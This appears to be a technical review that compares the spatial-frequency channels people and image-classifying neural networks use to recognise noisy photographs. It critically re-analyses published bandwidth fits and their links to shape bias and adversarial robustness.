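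A more successful simulation used only 2% of the pixels, clustered around the eyes. This restriction made it fail on coarse faces, as people do. However, it was two to five times as efficient with faces as with letters, whereas people were about equally efficient with both.

Nasanen (1999), in *Spatial frequency bandwidth used in the recognition of facial images*, used both masking and filtering. Noise impaired recognition most at 8 to 13 cycles per face width, and the band people used was just under two octaves wide. When he filtered the faces instead, people needed the least contrast energy at about 10 cycles per face width, less than for an unfiltered face. This is expected if people use a narrow channel, because much of an unfiltered face's energy lies outside the channel and doesn't help. Masking and filtering therefore gave consistent estimates of the best band for faces.

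Nasanen's numbers are also closer to Gold and colleagues' than they seem. Gold and colleagues' cropped faces were 140 pixels wide and 198 high, so Nasanen's 8 to 13 cycles per face width is about 11 to 18 cycles per face height. That range lies between, or very nearly between, the centres of the only two one-octave bands that worked.

People can still recognise faces from detail mostly outside the best band. *The role of high spatial frequencies in face perception* reports an experiment with faces that contained no detail finer than 15 cycles per face width. People recognised the faces almost as accurately from only the detail above 8 cycles as from only the detail below 8 cycles. The upper band, from 8 to 15 cycles, nearly coincides with the one in which Nasanen's noise did most harm, while the lower band lies mostly outside it.

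Faces also differ from letters in how the band changes with size. Oruç and Barton (2010), in *Critical frequencies in the perception of letters, faces, and novel shapes*, added noise to images of letters, faces and unfamiliar shapes shown at several sizes. The most useful frequencies, in cycles per object, changed with size for letters, mirror-image letters, unfamiliar shapes and upside-down faces, but stayed roughly constant for upright faces, especially at the sizes faces appear in conversation. A band measured in cycles per face therefore holds across viewing distances better than one measured in cycles per letter.

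### Why filtering and masking disagree

Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods give different results in people, and leave the question to future work. Part of the explanation is that observers can choose between frequency bands only when the noise alone is filtered. That is one of three designs from earlier research listed in *Identification of filtered letters in filtered noise* (Scharff and Ahumada, 2002). The other two filter the letter, either with no noise added or with the noise filtered in the same way.

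An invented example makes the difference clearer. Suppose a person and a network sort photographs of animals. The outlines of the heads are mostly at 28 to 56 cycles per image, and the texture of the fur is mostly at 56 to 112. They get these percentages right:

| Photograph | Person | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 96% | 95% |
| Only 28–56 cycles per image | 88% | 70% |
| Only 56–112 cycles per image | 75% | 80% |
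| Intact, with noise at 28–56 | 35% | 60% |
| Intact, with noise at 56–112 | 94% | 30% |

The person and the network can both recognise most animals from fur alone, so they perform similarly when filtering leaves only the upper band. But adding noise to that band barely affects the person and ruins the network's performance, because the person can use fur but normally relies on outlines.

The fourth row also shows a weakness of masking. With noise over the outlines, the person gets 35% right, although the fur is still clean and would be enough for 75%, so the person evidently hasn't switched to the fur. Masking therefore measures both which band people use and how reluctant they are to switch to another.

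Amplifying the filtered image adds to the disagreement. Fur that is too faint to notice in the original photograph may be easy to see once the experimenter raises its contrast. The experiment then shows that people can use this detail at a contrast it never has in the original.

### Filtered photographs and neural networks

Geirhos and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, gave people and three convolutional networks the same photographs in 16 categories, degraded in twelve ways, including low-pass and high-pass filtering. People did better than the networks on nearly all of the degradations. Networks trained on one type of degradation beat people on that type but did very badly on the others. A network can therefore learn to use a band it would normally neglect, much as people can.

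The gap in accuracy soon narrowed. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, again including low-pass and high-pass ones. The best networks, most of which had trained on far larger collections of images, beat people on most of the sets. They still tended to make mistakes on different images than people did, which suggests they reached their answers differently.

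The LAION-C paper (2025) argues that networks trained on huge collections of web images have probably already seen blur and similar damage, so the older tests are no longer unfamiliar. On its six stranger distortions, such as mosaics and overlaid shapes, the best networks matched or outperformed the best human observers. These results make it hard to argue that current networks fail on degraded images in general. However, they reveal little about frequency channels, because a high score on filtered or distorted images shows only that the remaining information is sufficient.

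Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information in natural images*, tested whether networks rely more on low or high frequencies by combining two photographs. They added the frequencies below a cutoff in one photograph to those above it in the other. A hybrid might have the coarse shape of a dog and the fine detail of a clock. As the cutoff rises, the hybrid contains more of the dog and less of the clock, and at some point a network changes its classification from clock to dog. The lower the cutoff at which this happens, the more the network relies on low frequencies.

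All of the robust networks tested, including adversarially trained ones, were more biased toward low frequencies than ordinary networks were. Blurring images before feeding them to a network also gave some protection against adversarial perturbations.

Each half of a hybrid interferes with the other, so this test is closer to masking than ordinary filtering is. But it gives only a crossover point, not a bandwidth. A network with a narrow channel at low frequencies could have the same crossover point as one with a wide channel centred there. Subramanian and colleagues say their masking results agree qualitatively with Li and colleagues' results, because the network channels they measured are centred on low frequencies. They also found that adversarial training widens the channel, which a preference for low frequencies alone would not predict.

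In *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers*, Peiris, Patel and Murray (2026) tested 18 networks and five ideal observers on photographs in 1,000 categories, with filtered noise added, to find out whether networks have wider channels than people because they use more of the useful information. The networks' channels were about two octaves wide on average. The ideal observers' sensitivity did not peak within a band like this. It was highest at the lowest frequencies and fell in proportion to $1/f$, so the networks left much of the useful information unused.

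The networks' efficiency in white noise was about $7 \times 10^{-5}$. If this is a ratio of threshold energies, as in the experiments on people, a network needs about 14,000 times the ideal observer's energy, or 120 times its contrast. This estimate comes from a conference poster and depends on how the researchers defined the ideal observer. An ideal observer is harder to define for photographs than for ten known letters, because a category such as "dog" has no single template.

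## Noise-masked photographs: the channel in 14 people

In a 2023 experiment, Subramanian and colleagues measured a bandwidth of 1.00 octave for recognising objects in photographs, and they concluded that people use the same channel for photographs as for letters and gratings. They had expected people to use a wide band, because objects in photographs vary in size and distance and often stand against cluttered backgrounds. The measured bandwidth depends heavily on how they turned people's answers into a curve.

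### The task

The experiment used 1,100 ImageNet photographs from 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle, clock and truck. The researchers cropped each one to 224 by 224 pixels, converted it to grey and reduced its contrast to 20%, so that strong noise would rarely push a pixel beyond full black or white. They then added Gaussian noise filtered to one of seven one-octave-wide bands, centred at 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image. The noise had a standard deviation of 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16, and at each level its total power was the same in every band.

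Five strengths and seven bands make a grid of 35 cells, although the seven cells with zero noise are the same condition. Each cell had about 31 photographs.

The researchers recruited observers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and tested them online. On each trial, an observer clicked on a cross, saw a photograph with 16 labelled buttons below it, and chose one with no time limit. Each observer did 50 practice trials with feedback and then 1,050 without, which took about an hour. Guessing would give about 6% correct. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 50% on the clean photographs, which left 14 people. Online experiments usually have more than 100, but the researchers judged 14 to be enough because individual differences were small.

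All the people and networks saw the same set of noisy photographs, which is included in the project's files, described in Ecosyste.ms' *Code for Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023). Each photograph appeared in only one cell. The 14 people therefore gave about 420 answers per cell, but all about the same 30 test photographs. If one cell happened to contain easy photographs, testing more people would not have corrected for it.

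### From answers to a curve

The analysis starts with the accuracy in each cell. This is part of an invented grid for one observer, who gets 90% of the clean photographs right:

| Noise standard deviation | 14 cycles per image | 28 | 56 | 112 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 90% | 87% | 87% | 90% |
| 0.04 | 87% | 63% | 67% | 87% |
| 0.08 | 73% | 37% | 40% | 83% |
| 0.16 | 53% | 13% | 17% | 70% |

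The threshold for a band is the noise strength at which accuracy drops below 50%. In this grid it is 0.08 for the bands at 28 and 56, while the observer stays above 50% at 14 and 112 even in the strongest noise. Subramanian and colleagues converted the thresholds to whole numbers, with 0 for a threshold above 0.16, 1 for 0.16, 2 for 0.08, 3 for 0.04 and 4 for 0.02. Each step from 1 to 4 halves the noise needed to push accuracy below 50%. The invented observer scores 2 in the bands at 28 and 56 and 0 in the other two.

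Next, they numbered the bands from $x = 0$ for 1.75 cycles per image to $x = 6$ for 112, so that one step in $x$ is one octave, and fitted a Gaussian curve to the seven thresholds:

$$f(x) = A\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

Here $A$ is the height of the curve, $\mu$ the position of its peak and $\sigma$ its spread. (This $\sigma$ has nothing to do with the standard deviation of the noise.) The three properties of the channel follow from these parameters:

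$$\text{bandwidth} = 2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4}, \qquad \text{centre frequency} = 1.75 \times 2^{\mu}, \qquad \text{peak noise sensitivity} = 2^{A-4}.$$

The exponential falls to one half at a distance of $\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4}$ on either side of the peak, which gives the bandwidth formula. The centre formula converts a band number back into cycles per image. The peak sensitivity is 1 when a noise strength of 0.02 would be enough at the centre frequency, and it halves each time the required noise strength doubles.

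Subramanian and colleagues give $A = 4.00$, $\mu = 4.50$ and $\sigma = 0.42$ for the 14 people's averaged data in their supplement. The centre frequency is $1.75 \times 2^{4.5} = 39.6$ cycles per image, and the peak sensitivity is $2^0 = 1$. The bandwidth is $2 \times 0.42 \times 1.177 = 0.99$ octaves, or 1.00 octave with the unrounded $\sigma$. The human channel therefore extends half an octave on either side of 39.6, from 28 to 56 cycles per image.

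### Two equal thresholds

The peak at 4.50 lies exactly halfway between the noise bands at 28 cycles per image ($x = 4$) and 56 ($x = 5$). At both of them, the height of the fitted curve is

$$4\,e^{-0.5^2/(2 \times 0.42^2)} \approx 2.$$

The curve is about 0.008 at 14 and 112 cycles per image, 1.5 octaves from its peak, and practically zero in the other three bands. It therefore seems to be based on thresholds of 2 in two neighbouring bands and 0 in the other five. If so, the average person dropped below 50% correct at a noise strength of 0.08 in those two bands and stayed above 50% at every strength in the others.

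The published standard errors offer a way to check this. A least-squares program usually estimates them from

$$s^2(J^{\mathsf T}J)^{-1},$$

where $s^2$ is the sum of the squared misfits divided by 4 (seven points minus three parameters), and $J$ lists how fast the curve changes at each point as each parameter changes. If the thresholds are 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 2 and 0 and the height is 4.00, the formula gives standard errors of 0.25 for $A$, 0.00 for $\mu$ and 0.02 for $\sigma$. The supplement has the same three values. Its list of network fits also suggests that the thresholds were whole numbers, because several quite different networks share identical values for all their parameters and errors.

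Two equal thresholds can't determine three parameters. Any curve that peaks midway between the two bands and passes through 2 at both of them has a bandwidth of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\log_2(A/2)}} \text{ octaves},$$

so a taller curve is a narrower one. Only the near-zero thresholds on either side limit the choice, and they do so weakly:

| Height $A$ | Spread $\sigma$ | Bandwidth (octaves) | Curve at 28 and 56 | Curve at 14 and 112 |
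|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.75 | 1.76 | 2.00 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 1.31 | 2.00 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 2.00 | 0.00003 |

The curve with a height of 8 fits slightly better than the published one, and taller curves fit better still, so the height of 4.00 probably reflects where the fitting program started or stopped. At that height, the two points lie exactly at half the peak, so the bandwidth equals the distance between them, which is the 1.00-octave spacing of the noise bands.

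The published curve has a height of 4 at 39.6 cycles per image, between the two bands, which implies that a noise strength of 0.02 there should be enough to ruin recognition. This is odd, because it took more than 0.04 in the bands half an octave to either side.

The small standard errors don't show that the estimates are precise, because the formula treats the whole-number thresholds as exact. A threshold of 2 could stand for any strength between 0.04 and 0.08.

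Fitting each observer separately gives a different bandwidth:

| Property | Fit to averaged data | Average of 14 separate fits |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth (octaves) | 1.00 | 1.43 ± 0.54 |
| Centre frequency (cycles per image) | 39.60 | 39.13 ± 2.98 |
| Peak noise sensitivity | 1.00 | 0.80 ± 0.28 |

Subramanian and colleagues considered the two sets of values similar and used the fit to averaged data throughout. But the individual bandwidths are over 40% wider on average, and they vary a lot. With 30 photographs in a cell, an observer whose true accuracy is 50% will often score 40% or 60% by chance. The invented observer above got 16 of 30 photographs right in the strongest noise at 14 cycles per image. With 14 right instead, the threshold there would change from 0 to 1, and the fitted bandwidth would go from 1 octave or less to about 2. Averaging the answers first removes most of this chance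 variation, but it leaves two equal thresholds, which don't constrain the bandwidth well.

The thresholds set an upper limit on the bandwidth but no useful lower limit. Suppose people use one fixed filter, as in Fletcher's model, whose gain is a Gaussian function of log frequency that peaks at 39.6 cycles per image. The thresholds are at most 0.08 at 28 and 56 cycles per image and above 0.16 at 14 and 112, so the noise power needed at the outer two frequencies is more than four times that needed at the inner two. The gain must therefore fall more than fourfold between half an octave and 1.5 octaves from the centre, which requires a filter less than two octaves wide at half its peak gain.

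The 2023 experiment also did not test the assumption of a fixed filter, because it used only one noise band at a time and so could not test additivity.

### The same answers, analysed again

Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues (2026), in *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream*, returned to the public data from the 14 people with a method that avoids the whole-number thresholds. It models the probability of a correct answer at every strength and frequency of noise. If $n$ is the noise strength, the sensitivity at frequency $f$ and the resulting drive are

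$$S(f) = e^{-(\log_2 f - \log_2 \mu)^2/2w^2}, \qquad D = n\,S(f).$$

The drive then passes through a function that levels off as the noise gets stronger, and the probability of a correct answer falls along an S-shaped curve as the result increases:

$$E = \frac{(1+\kappa)D}{D+\kappa}, \qquad P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{m(E-b)}}.$$

The program picks the values of $\mu$, $w$, $\kappa$, $m$ and $b$ that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable. This fit treats accuracies of 53% and 90% differently, whereas the 2023 method scored both as "above threshold".

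The new analysis also changed the definitions of threshold and bandwidth. The threshold is now the noise power at which the observer's accuracy falls to half its level on clean photographs, rather than the noise strength that brings accuracy to 50%. This penalizes observers less for mistakes they make even without noise. The bandwidth is now the range of frequencies over which the threshold power is at most twice its minimum. The 2023 bandwidth was measured at half the height of a curve that took only whole-number values, where zero meant that the threshold was above 0.16, the strongest noise in the experiment.

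With these changes, the channel is about 1.5 octaves wide, with an error bar too small to see on the plot. The two analyses differ by more than their widths of 1.0 and 1.5 octaves suggest, because they define width differently. The 2026 analysis measures width where the noise power is double its value at the peak. On the 2023 curve, that is half a step below the peak, at 3.5 instead of 4, and the curve there is only 0.44 octaves wide, less than a third of the 2026 width. The new estimate is more trustworthy because it uses every answer, and because Yancy and colleagues also found about 1.5 octaves with a new set of observers. Both estimates come from the same group at New York University.

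The reported centre frequency also fell, from 39.6 cycles per image in 2023 to about 19 in the 2026 paper. That paper's demonstration figure gives 14 for the typical observer. A channel 1.5 octaves wide and centred on 19 spans about 11 to 32 cycles per image, which barely overlaps the 2023 band of 28 to 56.

A better fitting method alone could hardly move the channel's centre from 39.6 to about 19 cycles per image. In the 2023 thresholds, noise at 56 cycles per image does more harm than noise at 14, but a channel centred on 19 would be more sensitive at 14. The more likely cause is how frequencies were assigned to the noise bands. In the supplement, the researchers describe their highest band as running from 112 to 224 cycles per image, but a picture 224 pixels wide can't hold more than 112 cycles in any row. If all the labels were one octave too high, correcting them would change 39.6 to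 19.8, very close to the new value. But both papers list the same seven band centres, so this explanation remains a guess.

A labelling error would have little effect on comparisons between people and networks in the 2023 experiment, because both were tested on the same pictures and any error would shift all the centre frequencies together. But it would mislead anyone who builds a filter at 28 to 56 cycles per image to match human vision.

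### The same channel as for letters and gratings

The claim that people use one channel for letters, gratings and photographs could refer to its width, its position or the mechanism behind it.

The widths are compatible. Subramanian and colleagues compared their 1.00 octave with earlier estimates of 1 to 2 octaves for gratings and 1.6 ± 0.7 for letters. The 2026 estimate of 1.5 fits those earlier estimates better, and the group now gives 1.5 octaves for all three kinds of picture. But the letter estimates vary so much that almost any width between one and two octaves would be compatible with them.

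The channels' positions are harder to compare. People detect each grating with a filter near that grating's frequency, so there is no single grating channel to compare with the one for photographs. For letters, the channel lies between 1.7 and 7.7 cycles per letter, depending on size. If an object fills half the width of a photograph, 39.6 cycles per image is about 20 cycles per object, well above the letter range. The 2026 centre gives about 10 cycles per object, which is still above the letter range but close to Nasanen's 8 to 13 cycles per face width.

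The narrow band is more puzzling because the objects varied in size. If people adjusted their channel to each object by the same two-thirds power as for letters, and the objects ranged from a quarter of the picture's width to all of it, the best frequency in cycles per image would vary by a factor of $4^{2/3}$, or 2.5, which is 1.3 octaves. Combining the photographs into one curve would then make the band look wider than the band for any single object. A combined width of 1.5 octaves therefore suggests either that the channel for one object is even narrower, or that people use roughly the same band for the whole picture whatever the object's size. Measuring the channel separately for large and small objects would show which is right.

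The 2026 paper also reports brain scans that bear on the mechanism. Ten volunteers viewed ten of the photographs, with the same kinds of noise, in a scanner that tracks changes in blood oxygen, which reflect the activity of brain cells. A program compared each pattern of activity with the average pattern for each clean photograph and picked the closest match. Noise reduced the program's accuracy most in a band about 2 octaves wide, centred on about 19 cycles per image. This band was similar in the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, and the ventral temporal cortex, a later area that responds to categories such as faces and houses. But the band of frequencies that produced a response when noise was shown alone widened from about 2 octaves in the first area to about 5 in the second.

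Subramanian and colleagues infer that the early visual cortex sets the width of the channel and later areas make the signal more resistant to noise. If so, letters and photographs would share a bandwidth because they pass through the same early filters. This would also fit Peiris and colleagues' finding that an ideal observer uses a much broader range of frequencies in photographs, since the narrow band would come from the visual system rather than the pictures. However, the program only had to tell ten particular photographs apart, which is much easier than recognising any bear as a bear. The volunteers were also watching for a colour change in a dot at the centre of the screen, so the scans measured brain activity while people were not trying to recognise anything.

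### Viewing distance and unlimited time

The 14 observers in the 2023 experiment had no fixed viewing distance, so the visual angle of the photographs is unknown. If a photograph was 6 cm wide on the screen, for example, the centre of the human channel would be 4.6 cycles per degree from 40 cm away and 8.1 from 70 cm. The result therefore can't be converted into cycles per degree or compared directly with the contrast sensitivity function.

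The effect on cycles per image is smaller. Under the cube-root rule, the difference between 40 and 70 cm would shift the centre by a factor of 1.2, or about a quarter of an octave. Differences in viewing distance may have blurred the average a little, but the noise bands were too coarse to show this.

Distance affects the upper edge of the channel in another way. From 70 cm, the finest noise in this example has about 23 cycles per degree, where human contrast sensitivity is poor, so it may have done little harm because it was hard to see. With unlimited time, an observer could also lean back or squint to blur fine noise while keeping the coarser outlines. Both effects would make the channel look narrower on its high-frequency side, and neither can occur in a network. Yancy and colleagues' 200-millisecond displays left no time to lean back, and the band was still about 1.5 octaves wide, so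 leaning back or squinting alone is unlikely to explain the narrow band.

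## The same test on 76 networks

Subramanian and colleagues also tested 76 neural networks on the noisy photographs. They concluded that networks use a channel two to four times as wide as the human one, and that adversarial training widens it further. Even so, they proposed narrowing the channel to make networks more robust.

### The networks and the entry condition

The researchers downloaded pretrained networks, mainly from a public software library and a collection that Geirhos and colleagues had assembled to compare networks with people. Most were convolutional networks from families such as ResNet, VGG and DenseNet. Others were networks trained on unlabelled pictures, vision transformers, and very large networks trained on far more pictures than the rest. The 76 networks also included ten versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in the strength of their adversarial training.

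These networks classify images into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, whereas the people chose among 16. To get one score for "dog", the researchers averaged a network's probabilities for all the dog breeds, and did the same for the other 15 categories. The category with the highest average was the network's answer.

Averaging matters because ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog and only a few kinds of clock. Suppose a network is given a noisy picture of a clock and assigns a probability of 5% to each of three kinds of clock and 0.3% to each of 100 breeds of dog. The dogs add up to 30% and the clocks to 15%, so adding the probabilities would give the answer "dog". Averaging them gives "clock", because the average is 5% for clocks and 0.3% for dogs.

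Before the test, the researchers rescaled each picture's pixel values by ImageNet's mean and variance, as is usual in training. Without this step, only 20 of the 76 networks classified more than half of the clean photographs correctly.

A network had to score above 50% on the grey, low-contrast photographs without noise, the same threshold the researchers set for people. Of the 88 networks available, 12 failed. They included AlexNet, two SqueezeNets and three BagNets, which classify a picture from small patches. The three ResNet-50s with the strongest adversarial training also failed, probably because reducing the contrast to 20% makes the differences between a picture of a bear and one of a dog five times smaller. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small differences, so these three may have ignored much of each faint picture.

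The networks were not shown the 50 photographs people practiced on, according to a copy of the project's files on Ecosyste.ms. With only about 30 photographs left in each cell, chance can easily move a network's threshold from one noise strength to the next, as it can for a single person.

### ResNet-50's channel

The researchers fitted the same Gaussian curve to each network's thresholds as they did for people. For ResNet-50, Subramanian and colleagues give a height of $A = 3.51$, a centre of $\mu = 4.49$ and a spread of $\sigma = 1.69$, so

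$$\text{bandwidth} = 2 \times 1.69 \times \sqrt{\ln 4} = 3.98 \text{ octaves}, \qquad \text{centre} = 1.75 \times 2^{4.49} = 39.3 \text{ cycles per image}.$$

ResNet-50's band has almost the same centre as the human one, 39.6 cycles per image, but is four times as wide. Converting the height of the fitted curve back into noise strengths gives the noise that should reduce ResNet-50 to 50% correct. The human thresholds below are the whole-number values implied by the published human curve.

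| Noise band (cycles per image) | ResNet-50 | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | above 0.16 | above 0.16 |
| 3.5 | above 0.16 | above 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.14 | above 0.16 |
| 14 | 0.06 | above 0.16 |
| 28 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 56 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 112 | 0.06 | above 0.16 |

ResNet-50 therefore fails in moderate noise at 14 or 112 cycles per image, while people still get more than half the photographs right in the strongest noise at those frequencies.

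The curve falls to half its height at about 10 cycles per image on the low side and 156 on the high side. But the pictures only go up to 112 cycles per image, where the curve is still above half its height, so the upper edge depends on the assumption that the curve is symmetrical. The thresholds show a channel reaching from about 10 to at least 112 cycles per image, a width of at least 3.5 octaves.

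### Width and overall sensitivity

ResNet-50 is also more sensitive to noise than people are in the bands where both are most sensitive. Bringing the network down to 50% takes about 2.6 times less noise than it does for people at 28 and 56 cycles per image, and at least 2.6 times less at 14 and 112. A network with a channel of the same shape as the human one, but less tolerance for noise at every frequency, could produce much the same table.

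The whole-number scores, which rise by 1 each time the threshold halves, turn this kind of overall sensitivity into extra width. Suppose two observers each need twice as much noise for every octave away from 28 cycles per image, and one of them tolerates half as much noise as the other everywhere:

| | 3.5 | 7 | 14 | 28 | 56 | 112 | Width at half height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 octaves |
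| More sensitive | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 octaves |

Both observers depend on the frequencies in the same proportions, but the more sensitive one has a channel 1.5 times as wide. The widths come from joining the points with straight lines.

The 2026 definition of bandwidth, based on a doubling of noise power, avoids this problem. On ResNet-50's curve, it gives

$$2 \times 1.69 \times \sqrt{2\ln(3.51/3.01)} = 1.9 \text{ octaves},$$

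compared with 1.5 for people. This is a rough figure, because the curve itself rests on whole-number thresholds, but it is close to the two octaves that Peiris and colleagues measured on average in 18 networks. So ResNet-50's channel is four times as wide as the human one by the 2023 definition, and perhaps only a quarter wider by the 2026 one. Subramanian and colleagues mixed the two in their 2026 paper, where they compared a human channel of 1.5 octaves with network channels of "around four octaves" taken from the 2023 experiment.

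The 50% criterion can also make a weak network's channel look too wide. Suppose that noise at some frequency makes every network lose a tenth of its correct answers. A network that gets 90% of the clean photographs right drops to 81%, well above the threshold, while one that gets 54% right drops to 49%, just below it. If noise at most frequencies had this effect, the weaker network would seem to depend on nearly all of them. The supplement's two widest channels, 8.9 octaves for a SqueezeNet and 7.7 for a BagNet, belong to networks that it lists as failing the entry condition.

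As a remedy, Subramanian and colleagues tested some of the networks by measuring the noise that halves each network's own clean accuracy, and found very similar channels. They didn't use this method in the main analysis because accuracies scaled separately for each network are hard to compare.

### Centre frequencies

The networks' fitted centres range from about 24 to 56 cycles per image, with a median of about 33, while the human centre is 39.6. In 65 of the 75 rows of the supplement's list, the network's centre is below the human one, though ten of those, including ResNet-50's, are practically equal to it. These results don't support the common claim that networks use higher frequencies than people.

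Networks depend on fine detail more than people do, but because their channels are wider, they also depend more on coarse detail. The lower edge of ResNet-50's channel is at 10 cycles per image, compared with 28 for people. Blurring a network's input would therefore remove only part of the difference between networks and people.

### Differences between the paper and its supplement

Subramanian and colleagues' paper gives a range of network channel widths from 2.30 octaves for ViT-B, a vision transformer, to 5.98 for a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with a budget of 1. But the supplement lists ViT-B at 3.51 octaves, and its narrowest channel, at 2.28 octaves, belongs to Noisy Student, a very large network. The list omits the ResNet-50 with a budget of 1 because it was one of the three networks that failed the entry condition. The median width is 4.2 octaves, so "two to four times" the human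 width of 1.00 describes the lower half of the list better than the whole.

The supplement's list also has 75 rows instead of 76. It repeats one network and includes three that had supposedly failed the entry condition. The number of available networks is 88 in one paragraph and 86 in another. The paper's plots and the supplement's list may come from different versions of the analysis, although the researchers don't say so.

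The 75 rows contain only 34 different sets of values. ResNet-50, for example, has the same fit as five other networks, including the much deeper ResNet-101. This is almost certainly because the thresholds are whole numbers, so networks with somewhat different accuracies often have the same seven numbers.

Small differences in accuracy can also have large effects. The list includes two ordinary ResNet-50s from different sources, neither adversarially trained, with widths of 3.98 and 4.45 octaves. A difference of half an octave between networks therefore means little on its own.

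### Shape bias

Most of the networks followed shape on only 10% to 20% of the cue-conflict images. The vision transformers and the very large convolutional networks followed it more often. Networks with narrower channels had a higher shape bias, and bandwidth alone explained 29% of the variance between networks. Bandwidth, centre frequency and peak noise sensitivity together explained 51%. This means that a linear formula of the form

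$$\text{shape bias} = b_0 + b_1 \times \text{bandwidth} + b_2 \times \text{centre} + b_3 \times \text{peak sensitivity},$$

with the best possible choice of $b_0$ to $b_3$, leaves prediction errors whose average square is 49% of the variance in shape bias. Three meaningless properties would explain about 4% of the variance across 76 networks by chance, so the relationship is real in this collection.

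People fit the pattern too, with the narrowest channel and a shape bias of 0.99. But by this relationship, narrowing a network's channel to the human width would not raise its shape bias to the human score. The slope for bandwidth is −0.22 ± 0.04, which probably means that shape bias drops by 0.22 for each doubling of bandwidth, since the researchers plotted bandwidth on a logarithmic axis. Narrowing a typical network's channel from four octaves to one halves it twice, which would raise its shape bias by about 0.44, from 0.15 to roughly 0.6. This is an extrapolation, because no network in the collection had a channel close to one octave wide.

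The correlation doesn't show that a narrow channel causes shape bias. The networks that followed shape most often also had unusual architectures or had trained on unusually many pictures, and either could have changed both the channel and the shape bias. Gavrikov (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization*, later removed the differences in architecture by testing 48 versions of a single network.

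Two networks from the 2023 collection suggest that shape bias can change with little or no change in the channel's width. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer revealed the category. This training sharply raises shape bias, but the network's channel is 3.70 octaves wide, only slightly narrower than the 3.98 of an ordinary ResNet-50. Another ResNet-50, trained on both repainted and ordinary photographs, has exactly the same fit as the ordinary network.

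The other case is adversarial training, which reduces texture bias and increases shape bias for reasons Gavrikov (2023) discusses in *An Extended Study of Human Like Behavior Under Adversarial Training*. According to Subramanian and colleagues, adversarial training also widens the channel, so it should have the opposite effect if wide channels caused texture bias.

### Robustness to attack

To measure white-box accuracy, the researchers attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each category, using projected gradient descent with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1. Across all the networks, only peak noise sensitivity predicted this accuracy; bandwidth and centre frequency did not.

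The researchers then fitted separate lines to the adversarially trained networks and to the others. Among the adversarially trained networks, the three channel properties explained 66% of the variance in white-box accuracy, and those with wider channels and higher peak noise sensitivity were more robust. Among the other networks, those with narrower channels were more robust.

Subramanian and colleagues suggest that the split reflects the S-shaped curve that an observer's accuracy usually follows as a task gets easier. The curve is flat at the bottom, where most ordinary networks lie because they fail almost completely under attack. Strongly trained networks lie on the steep part. Two straight lines may then be a crude description of one curve.

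The 66% is less impressive than the 51% for shape bias because it comes from far fewer networks. On average, $k$ meaningless properties explain $k/(n-1)$ of the variance across $n$ networks by chance. That is 3/9, or 33%, for three properties and ten networks, and 50% for the seven adversarially trained networks that passed the entry condition.

The researchers also say that bandwidth and peak noise sensitivity each gave a significant fit on their own among the adversarially trained networks. They fitted 18 lines, one for each combination of three properties, two outcomes and three groups of networks, and divided the usual significance level of 0.05 by 18 to correct for the number of tests. With ten networks, a single property would have to explain about 69% of the variance to be significant at that level. This is more than all three properties explain together, so either the group contained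 more than ten networks or the researchers tested significance in a different way.

### Ten training strengths and six fits

The ten copies of ResNet-50 were trained against $L_2$ budgets of 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5, where 0 means ordinary training. Subramanian and colleagues plot all ten and report that the channel widened as the budget and the white-box accuracy increased. They call this a causal effect because the networks differ only in their training. This is a reasonable inference about how training affects the channel, but it doesn't show whether the wider channel makes the networks more robust.

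The supplement has fits for only six of the ten:

| Training budget | Bandwidth (octaves) | Centre (cycles per image) | Peak noise sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.45 | 33.3 | 1.30 |
| 0.01 | 4.62 | 38.5 | 1.08 |
| 0.03 | 3.91 | 28.0 | 1.33 |
| 0.05 | 3.91 | 28.0 | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 4.87 | 33.5 | 1.19 |
| 0.25 | 6.40 | 30.2 | 1.01 |

The channel width varies little up to a budget of 0.1, by about as much as it does between two ordinary ResNet-50s. Only the network with a budget of 0.25 has a clearly wider channel, and it exceeds the 5.98 octaves the paper gives as the maximum. This network also has the lowest peak noise sensitivity, although the paper reports that higher sensitivity went with more robustness.

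The networks trained with budgets of 1, 3 and 5 classified fewer than half of the clean photographs correctly, and the budget of 0.5 has no entry. The widening therefore depends largely on networks for which a 50% threshold is impossible or nearly so. The researchers may have used the scaled thresholds to plot these networks, although they say they left that method out of the paper. A network that barely passes the entry condition would seem to have a wide channel for the reason given earlier, and strong adversarial training pushed ResNet-50 towards barely passing.

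### A weaker attack

A budget of 0.1 is larger than researchers normally use. Subramanian and colleagues repeated the test with the more common budget of 4/255, about a sixth as large, and 20 steps instead of 32. Narrower channels still went with more robustness among networks without adversarial training, but the correlation between bandwidth and robustness disappeared among adversarially trained networks.

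They suggest that the smaller attack is too weak to separate these networks. If even slight adversarial training lets a network resist it, all the networks will score about the same, leaving no differences for bandwidth to explain.

The sizes of the attacks make this explanation doubtful. Under an $L_\infty$ budget $b$, every one of a colour picture's 150,528 values can shift by $b$, so the perturbation can reach an $L_2$ length of

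$$b\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388\,b.$$

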